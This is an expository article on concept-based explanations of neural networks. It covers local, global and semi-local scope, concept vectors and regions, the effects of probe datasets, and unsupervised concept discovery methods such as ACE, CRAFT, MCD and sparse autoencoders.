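# Concept-based explanations of neural networks as semi-local explanations

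## Local, global and semi-local explanations

Concept-based explanation methods use properties that people recognise, such as "striped" or "wheel", instead of raw inputs such as pixels, to describe how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. They belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems understandable to people.

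Explanations of neural networks differ in how much of the network's behaviour they cover. A local explanation explains why the network gave its output for one particular input, such as why it labelled one photograph "zebra". A global explanation describes how the network behaves over the whole range of inputs in its task. A semi-local explanation covers a group of inputs, larger than one and smaller than the whole range, such as all photographs of zebras. Many concept-based explanations are semi-local, although they are often called global in the papers that propose them.

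### Layers, activations, attributions and concepts

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, and each unit in the layer (a neuron) multiplies those numbers by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, write the calculation for a single output neuron as

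$$y = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big),$$

where the $x_i$ are the incoming numbers, training determines the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ is usually the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-t})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The numbers that a layer computes for an input are its activations. In an image classifier the first layer receives the pixels, every later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces a score for each class. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, split such a network into a feature extractor, which turns the image into activations, and a classifier head, which turns the activations into a prediction. Most research on explanation concerns the head and the activations that feed it, and studies of the extractor mainly target its top layers, which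 are more likely to carry meanings that people can name.

An attribution is a score for how much something contributed to an output. The scores for an image's pixels form a picture of the same shape, called an attribution map, saliency map or heatmap. For a photograph that a network labels "junco" (a small bird), the map might be bright over the head and dark over the branch. The map is only a mask over the photograph. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the viewer has to conclude that the network chose the label because of the bright part. That step can be hard when one map mixes several features. In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) used a method that draws a separate map for each neuron. It produced about 8,000 maps for one image and a standard network, ResNet-34, which they reduced to ten so that a person could read them.

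A concept is a property that people can recognise in inputs and that the network may represent in its activations. In images, it can be a colour, a material, a texture, a part, an object or a scene. *Interpreto* (2025), a paper on a software library for explaining transformers (the type of network behind current language models), defines concepts more strictly as interpretable features that the model uses. A person can simulate the model if they can predict which concepts are active from the input, and the output from the active concepts. A property that people see but the network ignores is a concept only under the looser definition, and an investigator may want to establish that such a property has no influence.

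### Scope as a region of inputs

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give a definition that makes the idea of scope precise. Let $f$ be the function that the network computes, $X$ the set of possible inputs and $A$ a non-empty region of $X$. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a class of candidate models that people could in principle read, such as rule sets or weighted sums. A quantity $L(T,f,A)$ measures how badly a candidate $T$ reproduces $f$ on $A$, and $\Omega(T)$ measures how complicated $T$ is, for instance by its number of rules. Then $T$ is an explanation of $f$ on $A$ if

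$$L(T,f,A) \le \inf_{T' \in \mathcal{T}} L(T',f,A) + \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Omega(T) \le \kappa.$$

The candidate must come within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best available imitation of the network on the region $A$, and its complexity must stay below a limit $\kappa$. For a local explanation of an input $x^*$, $A$ is the ball $B_r(x^*)$ of inputs within distance $r$ of $x^*$. For a global explanation, $A$ is the task-relevant range $X_{\text{rel}}$. Fossemò and colleagues define only these two cases, but the inequalities do not depend on the shape of $A$, so we can define a semi-local explanation by letting $A$ be a group of inputs.

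A function that Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, use for another purpose illustrates the three cases:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 & \text{if } x_6 < 0,\\ a_3x_3 + a_4x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0.\end{cases}$$

For an input with $x_6 = -0.5$, the sum $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ equals $f$ exactly within any ball of radius less than 0.5 around it. The same sum is exact for all inputs with negative $x_6$, however far apart they are, so a group can extend far beyond such a ball. No single weighted sum matches $f$ over the whole range unless the coefficients are all zero, so a global explanation has to include the switch at $x_6 = 0$ or be inexact. Networks with the common ReLU activation, $\max(0,x)$, are also piecewise linear, but they can have a very large number of pieces, so a readable explanation of a group will normally be approximate.

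An attribution map is a list of scores and not a model with outputs of its own, so it fits the definition only under an interpretation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, describes the usual one for functions with limited nonlinearity, a linear approximation near the input. With derivatives as coefficients it reads

$$f(x) \approx f(x^*) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x^*)\,(x_i - x_i^*).$$

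The scores are then built from the coefficients of a simple model that holds near $x^*$. A concept score for a class can be read in a similar way, with a concept replacing the pixel and a group replacing the ball around $x^*$. This model has only one number per concept, so differences between the group's members become part of its error.

The review also shows why a global explanation may not help with a single case. One global technique finds a prototype of a class by searching for the input that maximises the class score, $\arg\max_x f(x)$. The prototype can help check that the score is high only for valid cases, but it is of little use for finding out which features counted for and against the label in a particular image near the boundary between two classes.

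### How two surveys define the middle category

Zhang and colleagues sort the literature along three dimensions. The first is whether a method explains a trained network or changes the network's structure or training to make it easier to interpret. The second is the form of the explanation: examples, attributions, the meaning of hidden neurons, or logical rules. The third runs from local to global, which they describe as a gradual transition. They call explanations between the two ends semi-local, such as one that explains a group of similar inputs together.

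The progression from local to global is clearest with rules. A local rule lists the features whose presence or absence led to one input's label. Anchors, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, produces semi-local if-then rules. The prediction is almost always the same for the similar examples that such a rule covers. A rule set or decision tree extracted from the whole network is global.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to attribution. An earlier survey had treated saliency maps and concept attribution as different types of explanation, but Zhang and colleagues treat both as attribution, differing in scope. A saliency map attributes a prediction to pixels in a single image, such as a photograph of a junco. TCAV, a method by Kim and colleagues, attributes predictions to a concept, for example by measuring how sensitive the prediction "zebra" is to the presence of stripes. It represents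 stripes by a concept vector, a direction in a layer's activations learned from examples with and without stripes. This simplification is useful because it makes the step from pixels in one image to concepts in many images a matter of degree. However, the survey by Zhang and colleagues leaves the semi-local category underdeveloped. Its table of example explanations puts semi-local in the same column as local, and TCAV is classified as global.

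In Wan and colleagues' survey, a semi-local explanation targets a group of samples that belong to the same category or share a semantic concept. They distinguish three targets. An entity is an individual face, person or vehicle that the network has to recognise across many images. A semantic concept is an attribute such as a texture or a part. A category is a class label, the most common target in visual recognition. Here the explanation describes the class as the network represents it, with its representative members and its boundary. These targets can overlap, and the survey lists TCAV under both concepts and categories. Global explanations, by contrast, concern the whole model or its individual neurons, independently of any category.

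Zhang and colleagues define the category between local and global explanations by a region of input space, which can be any group of similar inputs, whereas Wan and colleagues define it by a semantic label. The region definition covers both, since a label picks out the inputs to which it applies. Under that definition, a TCAV score for stripes and zebras is semi-local because it describes the network's behaviour on zebra images but not on truck images.

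### Three ways to form the group

The most direct way to form a group $A$ is to take all inputs of class $k$, where the class is either the true label or the network's prediction. A zebra photograph that the network classifies as "horse" belongs to the group of true zebras but not to the group of predicted zebras. An explanation restricted to predicted zebras therefore cannot show why the network misclassifies some real ones. *ReasonX* (2026), a paper on reasoning over explanations with logical constraints, describes research on group explanations as concerned with sub-populations of similar instances that receive the same prediction.

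A group can also consist of inputs that share a concept. For example, the group of all striped images includes several classes, such as zebras, tigers and deckchairs. With this group, one can test whether stripes have the same effect on the network wherever they appear, which is not possible with images of zebras alone.

Or the members can be inputs that the network decides for similar reasons, whatever they look like. Amoukou and Brunel build groups in roughly this way for tabular data. For each variable $j$ they compare a model that has all the variables with a model trained without $j$, and compute for each observation the loss in predictive quality,

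$$\Delta_j(X,Y) = V(f_0(X),Y) - V(f_{-j}(X),Y),$$

where $V$ scores a prediction against the true value $Y$. Each observation becomes a list of such losses, one per variable, and a clustering algorithm groups observations with similar lists. Members of a cluster need not be near one another in the original input space. The average loss in the cluster then serves as the explanation for each member. Because the method trains a new model for every omitted variable, its scores describe the usefulness of variables for the prediction task more than the inner workings of one fixed network. For a fixed network, researchers can cluster its attribution maps instead.

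Classes and concepts have names before the analysis begins, but nothing guarantees that the network treats all their members alike. Clusters of reasons are homogeneous by design. Amoukou and Brunel look for regions in which each $\Delta_j$ varies as little as possible. But the clusters have no names, so somebody has to inspect their members to work out what they have in common.

### Regional, cohort, group and glocal

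Several other words refer to explanations of intermediate scope. "Regional", as Amoukou and Brunel use it, implies a partition, so that each input falls into exactly one region. A cohort can instead have one individual at its centre. In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019), the cohort of a target $t$ for a set of variables $u$ is

$$C_{t,u} = \{\, i : z_{tj}(x_{ij}) = 1 \text{ for all } j \in u \,\},$$

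where $z_{tj}(x_{ij}) = 1$ means that subject $i$ resembles $t$ on variable $j$. If $u$ is empty, the cohort is the whole dataset. Every variable added to $u$ can shrink it, and at the end it may contain only $t$. For a loan applicant, the cohort might narrow from all applicants to those of similar age, then to those of similar age and income. Scope in this construction really is a continuum, with a global description at one end and a single case at the other. "Group", which Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Group Explainability Through Local Approximation*, also use, is the most general term and does not imply a particular way of choosing the members.

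"Glocal" usually describes methods that combine the local and global perspectives, which is how Kondapaneni and colleagues use it. One of their examples is the method of *Best of both worlds* (2021). In that paper's user study, some participants saw both the concepts the model relied on, on average, to predict a class and the concepts relevant to the specific image before them. The method thus gives two explanations of different scope in the same vocabulary of concepts, whereas a semi-local explanation is a single explanation of a group.

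*Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek, 2023) is an exception. It uses "glocal" and "semi-global" for an explanation of $m$ observations from a dataset of $n$, with $m < n$. Its models predict the chance that a shot becomes a goal. Because one shot reveals little about a player and the full set of shots reveals nothing specific to that player, the paper explains individual predictions and aggregates the explanations over the player's own shots. Zhang and colleagues' term for this kind of explanation is "semi-local".

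Papers also use "local" and "global" in different ways. *Interpreto* and Kondapaneni and colleagues both call an explanation of a class global. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) counts an explanation as local if it holds near one input or a group of inputs, and *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) extends "local" to a group of nearby instances. Because the label may not reveal an explanation's scope, readers have to check which inputs it covers.

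### Søgaard's objection

The semi-local category may be unnecessary if class-level explanations can count as global and group explanations as local. The review *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) raised this possibility for groups of patients. An explanation of a subgroup can count as global if one treats the subgroup as a population of its own, or as local if it combines single-patient explanations.

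Søgaard's workshop paper *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a taxonomy with no semi-local category. Søgaard examined ten existing taxonomies, including that of Zhang and colleagues. Six methods appeared in more than one of them, and the taxonomies classified four of the six differently. In his own taxonomy, a method is global if and only if it contains at least one "inductive function", a step that fits parameters by minimising an objective over the network and a sample of inputs. All other methods are local. Concept-vector methods are global because they fit a vector to examples. Group methods are local because, on his account, they need neither a fitting step nor a representative sample.

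The table compares his decisions on four methods with those of the two surveys. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes relevance scores backwards from the network's output to its input. Integrated gradients adds up derivatives along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. SpRAy clusters the attribution maps of many inputs.

| Method | Zhang and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
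| TCAV | global | semi-local | global |
| SpRAy | semi-local or global | local | not listed (clustering: global) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | semi-local | local | local |
| Integrated gradients | semi-local | local | local |

Søgaard's test is clearer than most alternatives, but it has hard cases. LIME fits a small linear model to a network's outputs on altered copies of one input. Taken literally, that is an inductive step, yet Søgaard classes LIME as local. The deciding criterion seems to be whether a method needs a representative sample of data, and LIME can start from a single input.

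The larger difficulty is that Søgaard's test classifies the procedure that produces an explanation, whereas Zhang and colleagues and Wan and colleagues classify, with some inconsistency, what the finished explanation describes. He acknowledges in a footnote that his definition deliberately ignores whether a method describes individual inferences or overall biases of the model. How an explanation is produced and what it describes vary independently. Averaging relevance scores over all zebra photographs involves no fitting, but the result describes a group. *Best of both worlds* uses fitted concept vectors to explain the label of a single image. Søgaard's argument therefore rules out semi-local as a kind of procedure, but not as a kind of description.

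His division is the better one for locating a source of error. A fitted component can fail to generalise beyond its sample, so Søgaard concludes that a global method can at best be faithful up to its expected error, and only on inputs from the same distribution as the sample. He argues that local methods cannot be unfaithful, because they only read off quantities such as gradients, which people may then misinterpret. This second claim depends on a narrow meaning of faithfulness. The gradient is always correct, but users act on claims such as "the network chose 'junco' because of the bird's head", which can still be false.

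Classifying explanations by scope tells the user how far a claim about the model extends and on which inputs to test it. A customer whom a bank's model rates as high-risk needs an explanation of that one decision. An auditor who suspects that the model treats a group of customers differently needs an explanation that covers the group, whether or not the method that produces it involves fitting a separate model.

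A concept-based explanation of a group requires both classifications because it usually depends on two sets of data. The first is the probe dataset, the labelled examples that define the concept and produce the concept vector. Søgaard's question about representative samples applies to this dataset. The second is the region $A$, the group over which an investigator measures the concept's influence. For example, an investigator might learn "striped" from photographs of fabric and measure its influence on photographs of zebras. If the fabrics are a poor sample of stripes, the vector may represent something other than stripes, and even a perfectly chosen set of zebras will not correct it.

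## How a concept is found inside a network

A researcher can choose a concept before looking inside the network, for example by using photographs of striped fabric to define "striped". Alternatively, an algorithm can search the network's activations for recurring patterns, which the researcher then names. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) call a concept that people define in advance "symbolic", and a cluster of samples that an algorithm extracts an "unsupervised concept basis". Both methods work on a network that has already been trained.

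### Concept vectors from labelled examples

The standard supervised method comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find "striped", an investigator collects some images with stripes and a second set of random images. The sets can be small, and for some experiments Kim and colleagues used only 30 images from a search engine. The investigator passes all the images through the network and records the activations $a(x)$ of one chosen layer. In a convolutional layer, which computes $c$ numbers at each of $w \times h$ positions in the image, $a(x)$ is a list of $w \times h \times c$ numbers. A linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets apart. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write this step as a minimisation, which in the present notation is

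$$(v,b) = \arg\min_{v',\,b'} \sum_{j=1}^{n} L\big(y_j,\; v' \cdot a(x_j) + b'\big).$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 for an image with stripes and 0 for one without, and $L$ is a penalty for wrong classifications. The boundary between the two sides is the hyperplane $v \cdot a + b = 0$. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped examples. Rescaled to length 1, it is the concept vector for "striped" in that layer.

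The vector describes how the layer encodes stripes. Its calculation does not use the network's output, so the investigator needs a further measurement, such as the TCAV score, to find out whether stripes affect a prediction.

In this approach, people choose the concept, its examples, the random images, the layer and, separately, the group of inputs to explain, such as all zebra photographs. The explanation leaves out any concept that nobody thought to test. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that the number of possible concepts is unlimited and that people may fail to pick the relevant ones.

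Any two sets of images will produce a vector, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random images each time. They accept the concept only if a t-test shows that the resulting TCAV scores differ from 0.5, the value expected if the concept has no consistent effect. This check removes meaningless vectors, but a vector for "car" that mostly detects roads could still pass easily.

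To see what a vector has captured, Kim and colleagues also sorted new images by their similarity to it. When they sorted images of stripes using a vector for "CEO", the top results showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the example photographs. The top three images of neckties for a "model women" vector all showed women. The vectors reflected the example images, including associations not stated in the labels.

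### Concepts as regions

Using a concept vector assumes that a flat boundary separates examples with the concept from those without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue in *Concept Activation Regions* that there is no reason to expect this, because the network never receives the concept labels. In their example, training a classifier on tigers, lions, cows and zebras pushes the four classes apart, but nothing in the training pushes the striped animals to the same side. Suppose the classes occupy the corners of a square in the layer's activations, with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite. A straight line can separate any one class from the rest, but no straight line can separate the two striped animals from the other two.

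Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They use a kernel $\kappa(a,a')$, a function whose value grows as two activation vectors get closer, and define the density of the concept at a point $a$ as

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_n^{-}),$$

where $a_n^{+}$ and $a_n^{-}$ are the activations of examples with and without the concept. The density is positive where examples with the concept predominate, and the positive part of the space can serve as the concept activation region. For large example sets they get the region from a support vector classifier with the same kernel, because it needs only some of the examples at each evaluation. The tiger cluster and the zebra cluster can then both belong to "striped", with lions and cows in between.

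Crabbé and van der Schaar ran their tests on three networks, which classified handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 bird species. For each concept, they trained the classifiers on 200 examples that showed the concept and 200 that did not, then tested them on a balanced set of 100 others. The region classifier was substantially more accurate than the linear one, especially in the deeper layers. For each class and concept, they also computed the share of the class's test inputs that fell inside the concept's region. This share correlated closely with the share that human annotators had marked as showing the concept, with correlations of 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. The corresponding correlations for TCAV scores were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52.

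The second comparison is weaker evidence against concept vectors than it appears from the numbers. A TCAV score measures how often a concept pushes the network towards a class, which need not match how often the concept occurs in the class. For example, a network might recognise crows by their shape and ignore the colour of their wings. The experiment shows that regions detect a concept better, but not that they describe its influence better.

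There is also a case for using only linear structures in the last hidden layer. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) point out in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* that a linear classifier head can use only what is linearly separable. In the square of four animals, the head can respond to tigers and to zebras, but not to stripes as such. A region in this layer may therefore contain information that the rest of the network cannot use in that form. This objection is weaker for earlier layers, which are followed by nonlinear steps. Using a region also means that no single direction stands for the concept everywhere, but an investigator can see from the separate clusters that the network treats "striped" as several groups.

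### Dependence on the probe dataset

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, kept the network and the explanation method fixed and changed only the probe dataset. The network classified photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The two probe datasets, ADE20k with 19,733 images and Pascal with 10,103, both carry labels for objects and their parts. The study compared three types of explanation:

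- For each scene class, they fitted a weighted sum of concepts to the network's predictions. With ADE20k, the concepts with the largest weights for "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink". With Pascal they were "plaything" and "road".
- They labelled 123 neurons with the concepts that activated them most. Sixty of the neurons received very different labels from the two datasets. One was "pool table" according to ADE20k and "horse" according to Pascal.
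- They learned vectors for 32 concepts from each dataset. The cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1 on average, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

The concept vectors averaged 92% in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, so poor classifiers did not cause the low similarity. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the image collections are responsible. For instance, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The researchers conclude that an explanation holds only for images like those in the probe dataset, which agrees with Søgaard's argument about fitted components.

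Part of the disagreement could also come from the classifiers. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) note in *Probing the Probes* that a layer often has far more activations than there are training examples. Many different boundaries then separate the examples perfectly, and different training algorithms arrive at different ones. Two vectors can therefore both detect "box" and still point in different directions. The disagreement still undermines the explanation, because the network's output may respond to movement along one vector but not the other.

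Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined whether concepts are easier to learn than the classes they explain. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first recognises the bed and then infers the room, which is implausible if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on the activations of a standard network, and scored both concepts and classes by average precision, adjusted for how common each one is. In Broden, which includes both ADE20k and Pascal, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. In a dataset of birds, the medians were 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for species.

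The problem also affected the concepts that were most important in explanations. For each of ten random scene classes, Ramaswamy and colleagues took the five most important concepts according to a method that splits each prediction into contributions from concept vectors. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, with scores ranging from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

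The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because the whole network was trained to recognise them, while only a linear classifier on fixed activations was trained for each concept. The network may represent bathtubs nonlinearly, so a low score doesn't prove that it has no representation of them. But a linear classifier that can't reliably detect bathtubs is still a poor source for a bathtub vector.

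Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, concepts that are easier to learn than the classes, and at most 32 concepts in an explanation. They acknowledge that the first two recommendations are hard to follow because few large datasets have concept labels.

### Correlated concepts

Even with a suitable probe dataset, a classifier can succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this on 148 object concepts in ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network. For each concept, they first trained an ordinary linear classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images without the object that this classifier had wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier to separate them from other images without the object. None of the second classifier's training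 images contained the object, yet it detected the object in new images with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier and 50% for guessing.

The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Some of this overlap follows from the design, since the ordinary classifier selected the images that trained the second one. What the ordinary classifier had learned about the real object could have influenced which mistakes it made. For the same reason, the 74% accuracy may overstate how accurate a classifier can be using correlated features alone. Still, high accuracy is weak evidence that a vector stands for the intended concept. Images that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated to match the ordinary "car" vector contained vegetation and pieces of road.

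The same mechanism makes the vectors for different concepts point partly in the same direction. In this experiment the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a cosine similarity of 0.44. Kim and colleagues had already observed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors far from perpendicular. Their remedy is to train the classifier on images of brown hair against images of black hair, so that it has to use the difference between them. The resulting relative concept vector can show which colour matters more for a class, but not whether hair colour matters at all.

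*Probing the Probes* tests several other remedies:

- Subtracting the unwanted direction. If $v$ is the ordinary vector and $u$ the vector from the mistaken images, both of length 1, the corrected vector is $v - (u \cdot v)\,u$. For "car" this made the roads and vegetation much less prominent in the generated images.
- Training with outlines. The classifier has to predict where in the image the object is, and not just whether it is there. The "car" vector then responded more to shiny metal and less to the street. This requires someone to have drawn the outline of the object in every example.
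- Using the same weights at every position in the image. An ordinary classifier can give a feature different weights in different places, and for "building" it often relied on the upper corners of the photograph, possibly as a sign of open sky. Shared weights greatly reduced this.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then scored the vectors on difficult examples, on how well they located the object, and on how robust they were to altered images. Shared weights and training with outlines generally made the vectors match the concept better. A classifier trained on outlines has an obvious advantage in locating objects, so the other two scores are more independent evidence. The results all come from one network and cover only objects, which have outlines, unlike a concept such as "old".

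In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue that the main error is testing concepts one at a time. If a brain-scan classifier relies on a patient's sex, income may also appear important because the two are correlated in the data used for the test. Their method, ICON, analyses all the concepts together with the outcome. It estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains given all the others, and assigns any shared part to the concept that contributes most. It also reports the proportion that none of the concepts explains.

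Rane and colleagues tested this on skin-cancer classifiers by adding an artificial microscope artefact to photographs. One classifier had never encountered the artefact in training and so could not rely on it. They examined this classifier with sets of images in which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance given to the artefact by a linear classifier that handles one concept at a time rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts and classes. With ICON, it stayed below 1% in the last two layers. ICON still detected the artefact in classifiers that had trained on images with it, and the artefact's share at the output rose to 43% as it became more common in the training data.

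In a simulation built so that only 15 of 100 candidate concepts influenced the network, ICON assigned about 22% of the total importance to the wrong concepts in the layer just before the output, compared with 39% for the best alternative. One layer earlier, the errors were 34% and 52%. The rule for shared variation can also underrate a concept that the network uses if a stronger concept is correlated with it. The method can only separate concepts that someone has labelled.

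### Clusters of image segments

ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, needs no concept labels. It starts from images of one class, which the user selects, and proceeds in four steps:

1. An algorithm cuts each image into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image. Small segments tend to capture textures and large ones parts or whole objects.
2. ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size and records its activations in one layer.
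3. A clustering algorithm groups segments whose activations are close together. Each cluster is a candidate concept, and ACE removes segments that lie far from the rest of their cluster.
4. The method computes a TCAV score for each cluster and returns the most important ones.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied this method to 100 classes in Inception-V3, an image classifier, using 50 images per class. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. An investigator working with labelled concepts would have found this only if they had thought to test jerseys.

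ACE loses information when it removes outliers. Ghorbani and colleagues justify this step with photographs of police vans, in which asphalt appears almost every time and forms a cluster, while grass appears only once and should be removed. This is reasonable for describing a typical police van, but if the network misclassifies the van on the grass because of the grass, ACE has discarded the explanation. The enlarged segments are also unlike the images the network was trained on, so their activations may be misleading.

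### Matrix factorisation and sub-concepts

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, criticise ACE for the loss of outliers and for placing each segment in a single cluster, although a piece of an image can show several concepts at once. In their method, CRAFT, the group consists of all images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong. An explanation based only on correct predictions could miss the network's biases and failures. CRAFT takes rectangular crops from these images, which avoids the need to fill in the area around a segment. The activations of $n$ crops form a matrix $A$ with one row per crop and one column per activation. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates it by a product of two smaller matrices:

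$$A \approx UW, \qquad (U,W) = \arg\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \lVert A - UW \rVert_F^2 .$$

The expression $\lVert A-UW \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared errors over all entries. If the user asks for $r$ concepts, $W$ has $r$ rows, each of which is a concept vector. The entry $U_{ij}$ is the amount of concept $j$ in crop $i$. A crop of a police van might consist of 0.8 of a "wheel" vector and 0.3 of an "asphalt" vector, plus small amounts of others. Because no entry is negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, which makes the result easier to interpret. The method requires non-negative activations, which any layer with a ReLU produces. For a new image, CRAFT keeps $W$ fixed and solves for the amounts.

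Some of the resulting concepts still mix several things, because a late layer may have merged what earlier layers kept apart. CRAFT refines such a concept $j$ recursively, by selecting the 10% of crops with the largest $U_{ij}$ and factorising their activations in an earlier layer. A "car" concept might then split into sub-concepts such as "wheel" and "windscreen".

Here the user chooses the class, the starting layer and the number of concepts, and the algorithm finds the patterns. The explanation leaves out the remainder $A - UW$. The recursive step narrows the group further, because the sub-concepts come only from crops where the concept is strongest. If distant cars activate "car" only weakly, they may never appear as a sub-concept.

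### Subspaces and HU-MCD

A single vector may be too narrow for a concept that varies in several ways. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore define a concept as a subspace, the set of all combinations of several vectors. Their method, MCD, treats the activations at each position in an image as a separate vector $\phi$. It groups vectors that it can write as combinations of a few others in the same group. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, then gives a small set of vectors that span each group's subspace. The user can start with images from one class or from the whole training set.

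Whatever lies outside all the concept subspaces goes into a leftover subspace. Each $\phi$ is then a sum $\phi^1 + \dots + \phi^k + \phi^{\perp}$, with one part per concept and one part left over. In the last hidden layer, where the score of a class is $w \cdot \phi$ plus a constant, the score splits in the same way:

$$w \cdot \phi = w \cdot \phi^1 + \dots + w \cdot \phi^k + w \cdot \phi^{\perp}.$$

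Vielhaben and colleagues call this a completeness relation. The contributions add up to the network's actual score, so no part of the score can be missed, as it can in ACE. However, the equation holds for any choice of subspaces, even meaningless ones, because the leftover term makes up the difference. The equation is informative only when that term is small, and it applies directly only where all the steps after the layer are linear.

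Yeh and colleagues describe another measure of what a set of concepts leaves out, which works for any layer. It divides the accuracy recoverable from the concept scores alone by the accuracy of the full network, after subtracting the accuracy of guessing from both. The result is 1 if the concepts suffice and 0 if they do no better than guessing. A set that lacks only one relevant concept can still score 0. In their example, a model outputs whether an odd number of $m$ independent binary features are present, and the score is 1 with all $m$ features as concepts but 0 with any one missing.

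Complete explanations can be hard to understand. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) found that people had trouble telling MCD's concepts apart. Their successor method, HU-MCD, keeps MCD's subspaces and completeness relation but starts from segments produced by the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines drawn by people. To process an irregularly shaped segment, HU-MCD passes a mask through the layers along with the image, which avoids most of the distortion caused by filling in the background.

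In a study with 41 participants, Grobrügge and colleagues highlighted a region in a test image and asked which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to. Participants identified the concept correctly in 70% of cases with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD. They rated 67% of the HU-MCD concepts as recognisable, compared with 46% for ACE and 50% for MCD. The study covered ten classes and excluded participants who scored below 20%, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings, but the differences are large.

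The improvement may have a drawback that this study could not measure. Segments that follow human outlines tend to capture objects and parts that people already distinguish. A pattern that the network uses but that has no clear outline, such as a colour cast over the whole image, is less likely to become a separate concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

For language models, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which resemble matrix factorisation but extract far more patterns. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes an activation vector $a$ for every token. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite $a$ as a combination of a few features from a large set:

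$$z = \max(0,\; W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d z + b_d .$$

In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

over a large collection of text, with the columns of $W_d$ kept at a fixed length. The squared term rewards an accurate copy of $a$. The term with $\lambda$ penalises active features, so that most entries of $z$ are zero for any one token. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the layer's activations and so plays the part of a concept vector.

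The list $z$ is usually much longer than $a$ because networks are thought to represent more concepts than they have neurons, a hypothesis called superposition. As Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain, a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. A network could use these almost perpendicular directions to represent concepts, as long as few concepts are active at a time.

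Each feature's group consists of the passages in which the feature is active, and what they have in common may not be obvious until somebody reads them. Researchers choose the text, the layer, the number of features and $\lambda$, and training determines the features. The explanation leaves out the error $a - \hat a$, and a larger $\lambda$ makes each token easier to describe but increases that error. A pattern that is rare in the text may never get a feature, because leaving it out hardly affects the total loss. ACE also discards rare segments, but it does so in a separate step.

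### Names that fit only the strongest examples

To name a pattern found by an unsupervised method, people usually look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and describe what they share. In the study of HU-MCD, for example, participants saw each concept as its ten most typical segments. But a concept is also active, more weakly, in many other inputs, and an explanation of the group covers those too. If a pattern responds to any white lettering on a dark surface, but its ten strongest examples all show the word "Police", the name "police lettering" would be wrong for most of the group.

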